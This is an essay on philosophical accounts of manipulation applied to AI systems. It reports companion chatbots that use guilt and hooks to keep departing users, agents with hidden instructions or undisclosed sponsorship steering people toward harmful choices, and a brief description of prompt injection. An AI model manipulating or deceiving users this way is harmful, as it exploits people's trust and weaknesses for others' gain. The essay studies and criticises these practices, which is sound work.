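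OpenAI now accepts some ads for health and financial products, and it revised its ad rules four times between March and August, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Battelle noted at the launch that the company reserved the right to add new formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers".

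## Accounts of manipulation, tested on nudges

Philosophers' competing definitions of manipulation are easier to compare if each one has to deal with the same four cases:

- An employer enrols new employees in a pension plan, tells them so in a welcome letter, and lets them leave by filling in a short form.
- An exercise app sends a message about walking at three in the afternoon, because its algorithm has learned that this user tends to respond then.
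- A shopping agent recommends a history book whose publisher has paid for the recommendation. It describes the rival books flatly and adds caveats to them. Every sentence is true, but the agent doesn't mention the payment.
- A user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, which replies that it exists only for her and needs her to stay.

The shopping agent is a simplified version of the assistants in the book experiment, some of which also exaggerated.

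### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Most of them earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

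They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages each way with the app's chatbot, and sent a farewell. Two people sorted the replies, 200 from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation for users' wellbeing. The abstract applies the 37% figure to all 1,200 farewells, but with Flourish included it is 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving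 too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The audit doesn't show whether the companies wrote these tactics into the chatbots' instructions or the models picked them up in training.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. The software then told them to send a farewell, and Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. After that, they could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

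| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

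All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The plea, which seems designed to cause guilt, added only 26 seconds, and how guilty people said they felt did not explain why they stayed. Curiosity seemed to explain the effect of the hint, and anger seemed to explain some of the extra messages under every tactic. These explanations are tentative because people rated their feelings only after the conversation. In 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person answered a series of pleas with "You have been more than enough".

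The neutral reply closes the conversation, while the others leave something to respond to. A harmless question, such as whether to save a recipe, might also have kept people for another minute, but no group in the experiment got one. The participants also hadn't decided for themselves to leave.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange and rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The plea raised their stated intention to stop using such an app from 46 to 70 out of 100, but the hint, which had kept people longest, had no detectable effect on that intention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of the research for a talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive manipulative intent.

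### Influence that bypasses reason or escapes notice

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Its best example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink. Among the four cases, the pension default comes closest, because an employee who never thinks about the plan ends up in it without any reasoning. The reader, however, thinks carefully about the shopping agent's descriptions, and the companion's user knows exactly what the chatbot has asked of her. Read strictly, this definition counts an ordinary pension default as manipulation and excludes both the biased agent and the guilt trip, a result few people would accept.

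A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. One good suit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, yet hardly anyone would call wearing it manipulative. Treating some appeals to feeling as rational could exclude such cases, but explaining which appeals are rational is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are too entangled for a contrast between them to define manipulation.

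Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware" of. One example is Facebook's 2012 experiment on 689,003 users, described in Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025). For a week, the company showed some people fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, and their own posts shifted slightly in the same direction. Nobody could have worked this out from their feed.

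The shopping agent is a clear case of hidden influence, because the reader can't see the payment or infer it from five book descriptions. The pension default isn't hidden if employees can understand the welcome letter. The reminder is harder to classify, because the user sees the message but probably doesn't know that an algorithm picked the hour for its effect on her. If the app explains this on a page she can find, the influence isn't covert in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense.

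The companion's plea is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be covert, because it is completely open and works only if the user notices it. The same is true of nagging and peer pressure. A definition that excludes all three leaves out much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Covertness still helps explain why some manipulation works, since a person can't examine an influence she doesn't know about. De Freitas's finding about curiosity fits this explanation, because people who saw through the tactic were less susceptible to it.

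### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. Noggle's model manipulator is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't support.

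In later versions, Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest, and Claudia Mills describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. These are all trickery accounts, because the target ends up with something faulty without realising it.

The view that manipulation is trickery fits the shopping agent well. The agent says nothing false, but it leads the reader to believe that its advice is impartial and to pay too much attention to the rivals' faults. The reminder usually involves no trickery, because it draws the user's attention to walking when she can walk, and that attention isn't misplaced.

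Whether the pension default counts as manipulation depends on why it works. An employee who stays in the plan through inertia hasn't acquired a false belief. But some employees treat the default contribution as a recommendation. If the employer set it at 3% of pay to limit its own contributions, and knows that employees will take the figure for expert advice, the default misleads them.

The companion's plea is a trick if the guilt it is meant to cause is inappropriate. Sunstein imagines a teenager who cries when her mother says she can't come to the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something she ought to consider, but if the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother. By the same reasoning, the plea is manipulative if the chatbot loses nothing when the user logs off. The experiment suggests that the plea may not cause much guilt in a first conversation, but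 under Noggle's definition a failed attempt is still manipulative.

Trickery accounts can't easily explain why a child who nags a parent for a phone is being manipulative, since the parent knows what the child wants and nobody has a false belief. The case better fits the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him.

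The companion's plea is pressure of this kind. The reminder would become pressure only if the messages kept coming until the user gave in. A default could involve pressure if employees had to explain to their manager why they wanted to leave the plan, but the short form avoids this. The shopping agent exerts no pressure, so not all manipulation works by pressure. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

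The easiest repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something similar in 1978, defining it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition covers far more cases, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

### Reasons and mistakes

Some philosophers try to define manipulation by how it affects a person's response to reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The assistants in the book experiment fit this description, because they promoted titles chosen at random for sponsorship, whether or not those books suited the reader.

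Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The target tries to respond to her reasons, and the manipulator interferes so that she fails. She may do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits the shopping agent better than the idea of bypassing does. The reader compares the books sensibly, but because the descriptions are skewed, her comparison leads her to the sponsored one.

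The pension default is harder for these accounts. Inertia would keep an employee in a bad plan as reliably as in a good one, so the way the default works doesn't track reasons. But an employer who chose the plan carefully did consider what employees have reason to do. Renzo's account raises a related problem. An employee who saves because she never got round to filling in the form is acting sensibly, but not for a good reason. It is unclear whether the employer has interfered with her reasoning, since she might not have thought about pensions under any arrangement.

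The job candidate's suit is a problem for Gorin's account too. It makes a good impression whether or not the candidate would be good at the job, so it doesn't track the employer's reasons for hiring him. Both accounts also have to specify which reasons matter. A user may have a selfish reason to go to bed and a moral reason to stay up with someone who is suffering, and a definition needs to settle which of these reasons the plea interferes with.

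In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake in trickery is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while in pressure it is an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. On this account, a user makes a mistake if she knows that she should sleep and that the chatbot's disappointment hardly matters, but keeps chatting as if it mattered a lot.

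The explanation works less well when giving in is reasonable. A parent might correctly decide that buying a cheap toy is better than an hour of nagging. The child has still manipulated the parent, but it is hard to identify a mistake. Sunstein objects instead that manipulators can prevent mistakes as well as cause them. For example, someone might trick a friend into not starting to smoke. He concedes that this objection is weaker if a "mistake" can be a flaw in how someone decides as well as in what she decides.

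On the mistake account, whether the pension default is manipulative depends on the employee. Someone who is content to be in the plan has made no mistake, but someone who would rather pay off a credit card and keeps meaning to fill in the opt-out form is acting against her own judgement, partly because of the default.

### Working with an approximate definition

Cohen, whose book also came out in 2025, thinks no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define manipulation. He considers it a cluster concept, so an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these examples. Several features strengthen the resemblance, such as exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency, having effects the target doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation,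 but none is essential.

This explains how a secret payment and an open guilt trip can both be manipulative. The shopping agent is not transparent and does not act as people expect an adviser to. The companion's plea is transparent but plays on loneliness or politeness. The pension default and the reminder have few of these features, although an app that inferred when its user felt low and timed its messages to those moods would have more.

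The drawback is that the concept has no clear boundary. Cohen also includes a good deal of behaviour that many people would not call manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities and make a conversation easier. De Marco and Davies's *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* announces a debate between Cohen and Noggle, with four articles scheduled for September 2026 and replies from other philosophers for March 2027.

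Sunstein also doubts that one definition can cover everything, but he wants one that lawmakers can use. He defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Earlier in the chapter, he writes "trickery" instead of "influence", but he broadens the definition because a person who says she'll be devastated if a friend misses her birthday party may be manipulating the friend without tricking him.

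Sunstein admits that the broader version covers too much. Someone who talks to an adult as if she were a child doesn't respect her capacity to choose, but isn't necessarily manipulating her. He accepts this imprecision for law and policy because the definition still captures many of the cases that should concern regulators. That is reasonable for a legislator, who can add exceptions and examples, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know why the borderline cases are borderline, because the definition depends mostly on "respect" and people can disagree about what respect requires.

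His verdicts depend on the details. A default isn't manipulative if the person who sets it hides nothing and makes it easy to opt out. But a car rental site that adds expensive insurance by default may be manipulating its customers, particularly if they can't easily see or change the terms. He also thinks it fair to call a supermarket manipulative if it arranges its shelves to maximise revenue from impulse purchases. A doctor who says that a drug halves the risk of a stroke, when it reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, is manipulating the patient at least mildly. Telling people truthfully what most others do isn't necessarily manipulative.

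### Where the accounts agree and where they split

Sunstein discusses defaults and guilt himself. The other verdicts in the table come from applying each definition to the four cases.

| Account | Pension default | Timed reminder | Shopping agent | Companion's plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, read strictly | Yes, if it works by inertia | No | No | No |
| Covert influence | No, if employees know about it | No, if the app explains its timing | Yes | No |
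| Trickery | Only if it misleads | No | Yes | Yes, if guilt is inappropriate |
| Pressure | No | Only if it becomes nagging | No | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake | Only for those who would rather leave | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster | Weakly | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Sunstein | No, if opting out is easy | No | Yes | Yes |

The shopping agent is manipulative on every account except strict bypassing and pressure, and few philosophers offer pressure as a complete definition. Depending on the account, this is because the payment is secret, the descriptions mislead, or the agent's enthusiasm has nothing to do with the reader's reasons. The agreement is useful because someone who rejects one of these explanations will probably still accept another.

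Under almost all accounts, the reminder as described is not manipulative. Its timing makes it more effective, but the user can still read the message and decide whether she wants to walk. A message that exaggerated the danger of sitting all day, however, would be trickery whenever it was sent.

Accounts of manipulation differ on defaults because they differ on whether relying on people's inertia can be manipulative in itself. If manipulation requires a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, inertia isn't enough. If it is sufficient that people reach an outcome without having reasoned about it, almost every default is manipulative, including one that requires employees to sign up. The accounts differ on guilt because they differ on whether an influence can be manipulative when the target sees exactly what is going on. Ordinary usage suggests that it can, which is a strong argument against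 requiring manipulation to be covert.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested agents much like the shopping agent on 233 people. Each participant worked through three hypothetical situations. Some chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, while others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might be over budget, require a costly subscription, or not exist. A harmful response to the quarrel might be self-blame.

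Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One agent tried to help. Another had hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful option. It got 100 points if the person chose that option, 50 if they chose a different harmful one, and none if they chose the good one. A third agent had the same aim and also a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

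| Agent | Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of techniques | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8% for purchases with the helpful agent, but the effect sizes in the results match 28.3%. By either figure, the agents with hidden aims did far more damage. They also made people less likely to switch to the good option, which happened in about 5% of cases for purchases, compared with 32% with the helpful agent.

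Most participants still described the agents with hidden aims as helpful. For purchases, 87% said so of the agent without the list and 79% of the one with it. In their comments on the purchases, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent without the list and 29% in the one with it, although nobody had asked about one. The agent with the list rarely used guilt, even in the emotional situations, where about 5% of its replies did so and 46% tried to make the person feel good.

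Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to influence people and that special techniques add little. The first claim is too strong, because both manipulative agents also had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, so the experiment didn't test a hidden aim alone. It also had no agent that argued openly for the harmful option, so it can't separate the effect of hiding the aim from the effect of one-sided advice. The products had no brands and nobody spent real money, which may have made people easier to influence than they would be in a shop.

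### Why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many hold that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning that it needs a justification that honest persuasion doesn't. Even this presumption has exceptions, such as misdirection in sport. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that manipulation is inherently bad, although he agrees that it often is. His position is easier to accept because his concept of manipulation includes so much harmless behaviour.

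Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it can't explain everything. A customer who followed the advice of Sabour's manipulative agents would waste money on a bad subscription or pay for a fitness tracker that never arrived. The companion's plea, however, took less than half a minute of the average participant's time, and people who read it disliked it far more than that loss would warrant.

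Many philosophers therefore appeal to autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life by her own judgement. The shopping agent interferes with this ability by controlling the information the reader uses to judge. Sarah Buss objects that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice, since the manipulator usually depends on the target making one. She adds that people value some kinds of manipulation, for instance in courtship. The best reply is that a person with false information is less able to reach her own goals, even if she makes the decision herself.

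A harder case for the autonomy view is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The manipulation supports her own free choice and may well be justified. Yet honest help would have been better, which suggests that something is still wrong with the manipulation. Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that it briefly undermines her autonomy but protects it over the following years. That answer seems right, but it won't satisfy those who think it wrong to override someone's judgement even for a short time.

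Another explanation is that manipulation treats a person as a thing to be operated. Mills writes that a manipulator regards reasons "as causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as useful as a good one. This fits the companion's plea, where the chatbot's claim to need the user works the same way whether or not it is true. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should never treat others merely as a means. Some versions imply that only unemotional, intellectual argument is acceptable, which would make most friendships manipulative. Renzo's version avoids this because it says the wrong lies in using someone's ability to reason for the manipulator's purposes, and an honest appeal to feeling doesn't do that.

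Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. The shopping agent, for example, might infringe the reader's right not to be cheated out of her money. An advantage of this view is that we can decide whether a given case is wrong without defining manipulation. But its defenders must find an independently plausible right for every clear case of wrongful manipulation. The companion's plea takes no property and threatens nobody, and a "right to leave a conversation without feeling guilty" looks invented to save the theory.

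Noggle's mistake account suggests that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This makes it hard to explain why people feel violated by manipulation but not by their own errors. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion is more useful for judging AI agents. She thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Customers expect a car salesman to favour his own cars and can allow for it. A person who asks her own agent to find a book expects it to work for her, so biased descriptions are worse coming from the agent than from the salesman.

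### When the target benefits

Suppose the companion chatbot combines the reminder with the plea, using guilt to get its user out of the house. At three in the afternoon, it writes that it will be miserable all day if she doesn't go for a walk. She goes, and the walk does her good, but she could still fairly complain that the chatbot made her feel responsible for a misery that didn't exist. If a message about the weather would have worked as well, the app should have sent that instead.

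Renzo argues that kind motives don't change this either. Someone who manipulates his target towards her own goals still doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue them. Sunstein makes a similar point against Barnhill's definition, which requires that the influence typically be against the target's interest. A salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up loving.

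*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers another reason, arguing that manipulation is objectionable even to people who care only about welfare because it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. The app may have no information about the user's sore knee. If it tells her why walking is healthy, she can weigh that against the pain. If it makes her feel guilty instead, she has nothing new to weigh and finds it harder to act on what she knows.

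A benefit can count in favour of an influence, and a large enough one can outweigh a small manipulation, but whether the influence was manipulative doesn't depend on the benefit. The pension default is acceptable on most accounts because employees know about it and can easily leave, and those facts would hold even if it did little for their savings. An employer who hid both the letter and the form might enrol more people, and some of them would retire richer. Those people could still object to how their employer had got them to save.

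## Manipulation without a human intention, in philosophy and in law

Learning software can end up influencing people in much the same way as an employer who deliberately hides an opt-out form, but without anyone having planned it. Suppose a European home-shopping company wants to sell more by text message. A language model writes hundreds of messages, and a learning algorithm tries each on a few customers and keeps whichever brings in the most orders. After a month the winner is "It's been quiet without you. Come and see what we saved for you", sent at eleven on Sunday nights. It works mainly on lonely people. Over the winter, one of them, a widower, spends €3,000 that he can't spare. Nobody at the company had thought about loneliness, and the algorithm's records contain only messages, times and orders.

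Many people would say that the widower has been the victim of manipulation, but there is a simple argument against it:

1. Manipulating people requires an intention to influence them in a certain way, such as by exploiting a weakness.
2. The software has no intentions.
3. The company's staff intended only to raise sales.
4. Nobody else had a part in choosing the message.
5. Therefore, nobody manipulated the widower.

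The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a similar algorithm, which tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase sales, votes or time spent on the site. The problem can also arise without such trials. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data, and that these systems may learn manipulative behaviour their designers did not intend.

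There is a good reason to think that manipulation requires an intention, although the obvious step is to deny it. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who has been looking at photos of her friends at parties and has begun to feel that her own life is dull. Her friend Brandon happens to text her an invitation to a concert, and in that mood she says yes. His message affects her just as a well-timed advertisement would, but he isn't manipulating her, because he doesn't know how she feels.

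### People who manipulate without meaning to

Even among humans, the intention to manipulate need not be conscious. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Someone who denies that Joan is manipulative, on the grounds that manipulation must be conscious, would also have to say that small children don't manipulate their parents until they can form fairly complicated intentions.

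Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how to bring it about. Her account is more useful for software than Joan's case is, because Joan may have a motive she hides from herself, and an algorithm has no mind and so can't have a hidden motive. But the company's managers fit Baron's description quite well. They wanted customers to buy, and they let the software use any message that worked. If that was reckless, they manipulated the widower even though they intended only to raise sales.

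Whether the managers were reckless depends on what they could have expected. If they had read about companion apps that plead with users to stay, they had good reason to expect that a shop's show of affection would work on lonely people.

### Judging the influence instead of the intention

A more radical reply is that no intention is needed. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), a collection edited by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, Sven Nyholm describes Amanda and Noel Sharkey's view that a technology has deceived people if dealing with it leaves them with false beliefs, whatever anybody intended. By this standard, the message deceived the widower if he came to believe that someone at the shop had missed him. But a stopped clock also leaves people with false beliefs, and it seems odd to call that deception, let alone manipulation.

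Jessica Pepp and three colleagues exclude such accidents by proposing that an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to affect people as it does partly explains why it occurred. Brandon would have sent his text whatever Alice's mood, but the algorithm kept the Sunday message because of its effect on customers like the widower. The condition can't be a complete definition, because an algorithm would also keep an honest message about a half-price sale if it got people to buy. We need another account to identify which of the influences selected for their effects are bad.

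Graff objects that nobody can explain many of the outputs of complex learning software. That is partly true here. The company's records show that the message survived because it sold more than the others, but they don't show whether it sold more because people were lonely. The company could find out by interviewing some of the customers who responded, but it has little reason to do so while the message keeps selling.

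If manipulation doesn't require an intention, we can say that the software manipulated the widower, but we still don't know who owes him an apology or a refund. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk's own chapter in the collection, separates manipulating someone from being manipulated. On this view, technology without intentions can manipulate people when an injustice explains their behaviour. Whoever is responsible for the injustice would presumably have to answer for it. In the widower's case, that would require showing that profiting from someone's loneliness is unjust and not merely unkind.

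### Accepting the conclusion

Some people would accept that the software manipulated nobody. On an instrumental view of technology, software is a tool, and only the people who use it can manipulate. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers whether people who accuse algorithms of manipulation are speaking loosely about the designers and companies behind them. That would be true if a company had told its software to target lonely people, but it doesn't fit the widower's case, because nobody at his shop gave such an instruction.

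Graff shows how hard it is to find the missing intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence either way. There may be no guilty employee either, since a company can cause harm that the organisation as a whole could have foreseen but no single person in it could. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is just as controversial.

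Graff therefore sets aside whether the influence is manipulation. He thinks it is wrong, at least presumptively, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to a housing company that negligently lets a building collapse on its tenants, which is wrong whatever the company intended. The widower also doesn't have to prove that the message caused his spending, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if it is impossible to show which of them got cancer from it.

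This gives a clear answer about who is responsible, but the answer depends on what counts as predictable. The staff could not have predicted that exact message, but they could have predicted that an unrestricted search for messages that sell would find some that exploit people's weaknesses. It seems fairer to judge them by the more general prediction, because a builder can be responsible for a collapse without having known which beam would fail.

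### Looser senses of manipulation

Nyholm prefers a middle position. A self-driving car gets from one place to another by itself, so it has some kind of agency, but it can't act on moral reasons or bear responsibility for what it does. Similarly, software can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way, by deceiving them, pressuring them or playing on their needs, without being a manipulator in the full sense. Pepp and her colleagues also consider treating machines as if they could manipulate, even if they literally can't, and changing the concept of manipulation to include them.

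These proposals describe the Sunday message well enough, but a new label doesn't make anyone answerable for it. Nyholm's other suggestion helps more with this. He argues that software generally works as part of a team with the people who design, monitor and update it and decide whether to keep using it. The team can manipulate someone even if the software does most of the work.

On the team view, the company's responsibility also grows over time. In the first week, the staff may not know which message is selling best. By spring they have the sales figures and perhaps some complaints, and if they leave the message running, they can no longer say that the software chose it without them.

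*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) challenges the premise that software has no intentions. Setting aside consciousness and free will, it argues that AI systems show "functionally intentional behaviour" when they pursue an objective or optimise for a reward. In this sense, the shop's algorithm intends to get orders. It is harder to say that it intends to exploit loneliness, because nothing in its records represents loneliness. An agent built on a language model could be different. If it writes in its working notes that a customer seems lonely and will respond to affection, and then sends an affectionate message, exploiting the loneliness is part of its plan. The notes may not accurately reflect what produced the message, but they are better evidence of its intention than a sales figure.

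An intention of this kind doesn't make the software usefully answerable, since it usually has no money to pay compensation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an exception: an AI with no human operator that trades shares through bank accounts it controls. There would then be no operator to blame, as there usually is. The paper recommends finding ways to hold either the AI or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. The widower's case is easier because his shop has a name, an address and a bank account.

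### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, keeps a role for intention but asks for much less of it. On his account, a manipulator *M* meets two conditions:

- *M* aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- *M* disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so.

Klenk calls this careless influence. *M* manipulates if *M* would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons, whether or not *M* wants to mislead anybody. Klenk applies the test to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen anything that increased use of the app, but not if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate.

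The shop fails this test because it would have sent any message that brought in orders, whether or not the message told customers anything about the goods. The account also explains why it doesn't matter how likely the widower was to notice the trick. Klenk argues that whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on the manipulator, not on how alert the target is. Otherwise, the easiest policy would be to tell people to be more careful.

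Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, applies the idea directly to software. He argues that aiming to maximise a behaviour necessarily displaces the aim of revealing reasons for it. This is too strong, because a company could have people approve only messages that give accurate, relevant information, and let the algorithm maximise sales within that set. The system as a whole would then not be indifferent to revealing reasons, even though the algorithm still would be. Klenk's claim does fit a system without this restriction, like the one in the example.

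Klenk counts a great deal as manipulation, including a school board that puts healthy food where pupils will take it and a mother who promises little Daniel chocolate if he goes to bed. His account could also include much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. His position is consistent, but it means that showing the shop was careless in his sense is not enough to show it did wrong. That conclusion must rest on the lonely customers' losses or on the fact that the shop pretended to care.

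The Encyclopedia also mentions the possibility of calling an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This is closer to negligence than Klenk's account is, because he uses "carelessness" to mean not trying to reveal reasons. A designer who tests every message for emotional pressure but overlooks one that applies it isn't indifferent, but may still have been negligent if the tests were poor.

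Defining manipulation by the designer's carelessness gives odd results. If two shops sent the same message to the same widower, only the message from the shop with the more careless designers would be manipulative. Carelessness does make good sense as a test of responsibility. It is better to judge whether the message exploited the widower by how it worked, and who should answer for it by who could have prevented it.

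### Who may be doing the steering

In the example, only one company is involved. An AI agent often combines a model, instructions, search tools and other software from several suppliers, so the first task is to find out whose influence the user is under. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They separate four kinds of influence:

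- People can use their own agents to manipulate others. If a landlord tells his agent to frighten a tenant into signing, there is a human intention and no puzzle.
- An agent can steer the person it is talking to, as the shop's software does. This is where the argument about missing intentions applies.
- Outsiders can tamper with an agent. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. The attacker is the manipulator, though whoever left the agent open to the attack may share the blame.
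- Advertisers, platforms, model developers and suppliers of tools can shape an agent's behaviour by lawful means, such as contracts, default settings and commissions. No one has to attack the agent or instruct it to lie.

Commercial influence of the last kind is easy to miss because every step can look routine. Suppose a travel agent program gets hotel data from a supplier that puts hotels that pay it a commission at the top of the list. The program's developer may not know about the commission, and neither the hotels nor the supplier has any contact with the user. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that tells someone to stand up and move around. If it does this because her vital signs suggest a health risk, it is helping her. If its main purpose is to make her comply with an insurer's rules, the same prompt may be exploitative, though she sees no difference.

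They also set conditions for meaningful human oversight. The responsible person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Someone who sees only the agent's final recommendation lacks that information, and another company may hold the records that would supply it.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes a way to divide responsibility among the many parties involved. He traces an AI system's output through a series of human choices: setting the objective, selecting the data and training the model, deploying it with particular instructions and safeguards, typing a request, and monitoring what happens afterwards. He holds each person responsible according to how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. One of his examples is a health-care algorithm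 that selected patients for extra care by their past medical costs instead of their needs. Although the bias did not come from malice, this choice of measure meant that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

Hilbert's chain of choices doesn't refute the argument that nobody intended to exploit the widower. People can choose a goal without intending every means by which software might reach it, and Hilbert himself says that harmful outputs are rarely intended. But he rejects the inference that nobody is therefore answerable. That inference is mistaken in law as well as in ethics, since drivers are liable for accidents they never intended.

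### The European ban on manipulative AI

The first ban in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Nallur and colleagues quote similar wording from a draft of the Act's preamble. The word "effect" allows a regulator to act without proving that anyone aimed to distort behaviour.

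For the ban to apply, the technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm, and that harm can build up over time.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intention after all. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, however, the test is what a technique is designed to do or objectively aims at. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without its provider wanting it to. This is close to the views of Pepp and Klenk, which also don't depend on conscious intentions. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what "purposefully" means.

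The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate that information and choose freely. A recommendation based on the user's stated preferences, with settings she can change, would normally be lawful. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are not manipulative in themselves.

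The table applies the ban to the Sunday message and to an agent that recommends a book without revealing that the publisher paid.

| Condition | Sunday-night message | Book with a hidden payment |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable | Probably |
| Appreciably impairs an informed decision | Hard to prove | Probably |
| Causes a decision the person would not have made | Yes, for the widower | Often |
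| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Yes, if losses like his were likely | No |

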